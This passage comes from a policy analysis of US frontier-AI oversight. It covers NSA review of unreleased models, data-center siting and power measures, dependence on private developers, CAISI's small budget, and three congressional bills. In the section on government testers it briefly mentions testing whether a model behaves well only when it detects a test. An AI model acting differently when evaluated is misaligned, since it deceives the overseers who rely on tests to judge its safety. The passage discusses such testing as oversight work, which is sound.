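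VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name them, so outsiders can't judge how much the agency has slowed development. If he is right, the government has intervened more often than the June delays suggest.

### Helping companies build faster

The government was also trying to make the same companies build faster. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to speed up permits and offer federal land for data centers that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. The Energy Department chose four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases that October.

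The government already owns these sites, some have strong grid connections left over from nuclear work, and armed guards are easier to arrange there than at a business park. A developer leases the land and pays for the building, so the Treasury needs little new money. The government could also write conditions into the lease, such as better security or a share of the computing. This would be a cheap way to get some of what Aschenbrenner wanted from his secure project.

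The Energy Department originally aimed to have data centers running on its land by the end of 2027, so the program explains little of the capacity that companies had in 2026. Colossus in Memphis and the OpenAI site at Abilene both went up on private land. Most data centers on private land don't need a full federal environmental review. State regulators usually issue their air permits, and local officials decide on zoning. Faster federal reviews help most when a project crosses federal land or needs a long transmission line.

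Power has been the more pressing problem. Starting in May 2025, the Energy Department used an emergency law to stop old power plants from closing, beginning with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. The plant's owner put the net cost through September at about $80 million, and electricity customers pay it. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked federal regulators to write rules to connect very large users to the grid faster. In December the regulators ordered the operator of the largest American grid to set terms for data centers built beside power plants.

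Keeping an old plant open only preserves existing electricity supply, and a faster grid connection doesn't make a turbine arrive sooner. The administration's larger plan for power plants depended on a transfer of money that the House committee left out of its energy bill. The measures may have prevented worse shortages, but they had not removed the bottleneck by October 2026, when Microsoft was still waiting for delayed data-center capacity.

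Defense contracts have even less effect on how fast companies grow. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million for each developer over two years. Anthropic earned that much about every 26 hours at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The contracts matter more for what they let the military do with the models and for the experience companies gain on classified networks.

These policies can also conflict with the restrictions. A company deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a data center wants a permit and a power supply, but it also wants to know that it can sell the model it trains there. A few more sudden withdrawals like the one in June could make investors cautious, although Anthropic's share sale five months later suggests that the June withdrawal alone did not.

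### Reliance on the companies and competition from abroad

The ban on Anthropic showed how much the government already depended on private models. Trump wrote that the country did not need Anthropic's technology, but he let the Pentagon keep using it for six more months. Seven weeks later, on April 17, Amodei discussed cooperation on Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports from around that time, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, said the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The government had no comparable model of its own, so giving up Mythos would have meant accepting worse defenses against hackers.

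The government also depended on companies for information. Amazon, which reportedly raised the alarm over Fable 5, supplies Anthropic with computers, owns part of it and sells AI models of its own. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a kind, because they can see problems that officials can't. That could be useful, but a supplier with Amazon's commercial interests is a poor substitute for a public inspector.

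Foreign developers also limit what the US government can achieve by restricting American companies. Chinese companies publish some of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The government can't use export controls to withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied. If American models become harder to get, or likely to disappear without warning, customers abroad have a reason to build on Chinese ones. Stratfor warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

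How serious this is depends on the size of the American lead. If Chinese models are half a year behind, a 19-day delay does little harm, and most customers would wait. A year-long ban would let Chinese developers catch up, and the dangerous ability would then be available anyway. A government can use delays to give defenders time to fix particular flaws, but not to keep an ability unavailable for long unless China agrees to do the same.

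### The government's own testers

The government has to decide which models are dangerous, and its civilian office for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, which Paul Christiano joined from the private sector. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, mainly for cyber, biological and other security risks.

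For fiscal 2026 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, which has had at most a few dozen staff. The four hyperscalers spend that much on capital expenditure in about six minutes. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $10 million would pay for eight people and leave nothing for computers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work for a much smaller economy, has about £66 million a year, roughly nine times as much. House appropriators want to extend stopgap funding to March 2027, which would normally hold CAISI near its 2026 level, although the June order gave the government far more to test.

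The NSA is better equipped. According to VandeHei, it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack leading models in search of flaws and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, though only some of them know about AI. Its staff already have security clearances, and it can keep a company's secrets.

Relying on the NSA has drawbacks. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to leave open a flaw that a civilian tester would want fixed. Its secrecy makes its mistakes hard to challenge. Its expertise is in codes and computer security, so testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or behaves well only when it detects a test, would require other specialists.

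Testing is still far easier to staff than development. A good evaluation team might need 200 people and enough computing to run existing models, but not the huge clusters needed to train new ones. At Anthropic's average cost per person, 200 people would cost about $257 million a year, which is 25 times CAISI's budget but only 0.2% of the cost of a program the size of the Manhattan Project. Some excellent people will also accept lower pay for this work, as the researchers who joined the British institute did.

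### The bills before Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add |
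|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) | a regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

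The main gain from legislation would be a legal basis for intervening. Commerce would no longer have to stretch export law to stop a domestic release, and a company could cite the statute if officials exceeded their authority under it. Schiff's bill would replace June's informal approvals with a license. The SAFE AI Act would extend to unreleased models, which matters if developers use their strongest systems for research long before releasing them.

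The bills would not solve the staffing problem by themselves. Congress would still have to fund any regulator it created, and inspectors inside several companies would need to understand the research well enough to notice when something was wrong. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 must start again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, most of its measures would not begin until 18 months later, in the second half of 2028. At the pace of 2025, perhaps ten more leading models would have come out by then.
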